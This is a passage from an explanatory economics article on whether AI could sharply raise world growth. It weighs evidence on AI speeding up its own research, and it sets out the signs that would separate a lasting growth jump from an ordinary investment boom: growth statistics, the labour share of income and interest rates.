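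This suggests that AI research is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, and the true gap may be wider. Cunningham and his co-authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. Research also depends on computing power, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity.

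The threshold is uncertain, though. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort triples. Cunningham and his co-authors cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so older estimates of effort may already be out of date.

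There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than that it is strong enough. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its staff's, the share of cases in which the model did better rose from 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But computing power may run short. If spending on it started at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed total world output in just over four years.

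Acceleration in AI research also wouldn't necessarily raise world growth. An AI system could become extremely good at improving algorithms, because it can check the results immediately, and still be poor at running a clinic. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might later spread to other tasks if it produced an algorithm that learns from very few examples.

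### Telling a jump from a boom

A jump on the scale Hanson describes would be obvious. He writes that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution by his measure, world output would be doubling every year within three years of when growth first noticeably departed from normal. Smaller increases would take much longer to confirm. Since 2000, annual world growth has varied around its average by about two percentage points, largely because of the crises of 2009 and 2020. If this variation is independent from year to year, it would take roughly (4/*x*)² years to distinguish an extra *x* points of growth from normal variation.

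| Lasting rise in world growth | Years before it stands out |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 3 points, a doubling | 2 |
| 10 points | Less than 1 |

Revisions add to the uncertainty. The American growth figure for the third quarter was revised by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than information technology added to growth in the late 1990s. One strong quarter, or even one strong year, provides very little evidence of a sustained increase in growth, particularly after a recession.

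Other data could help to distinguish a jump from a building boom. A jump should continue after construction slows, when a boom would fade, and it should raise output per hour at firms that use AI, including those outside the technology industry. The share of income going to workers should also fall. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) points out that in every standard model of automation and growth, this share approaches zero once automation is advanced enough. A building boom needs electricians and construction workers and may raise their wages. A falling share is a less reliable sign in the early stages, because machines can raise wages before they lower them and because the rich may keep paying for human service.

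Interest rates might rise before output does. Under Hanson's rule, investors require a return of about 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person, so they would require 16% if they expected that growth to be 13% a year. A small increase in rates would not show that investors expect such growth, because heavy borrowing by governments and data-centre builders also pushes rates up. But an ordinary boom would not keep inflation-adjusted rates as high as 16% for long.

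Even a clear increase in growth may not last. In 1965, fifteen years into the post-war boom, an economist could reasonably have concluded that a new era had begun, but growth slowed after 1973. If AI raised world growth to 6%, economists could tell within two or three years that something had changed, but they might need another twenty to rule out a repeat of the post-war boom. They would need much less time if growth reached 30% a year, because world product would grow about fourteenfold in a decade, far more than in any earlier boom.
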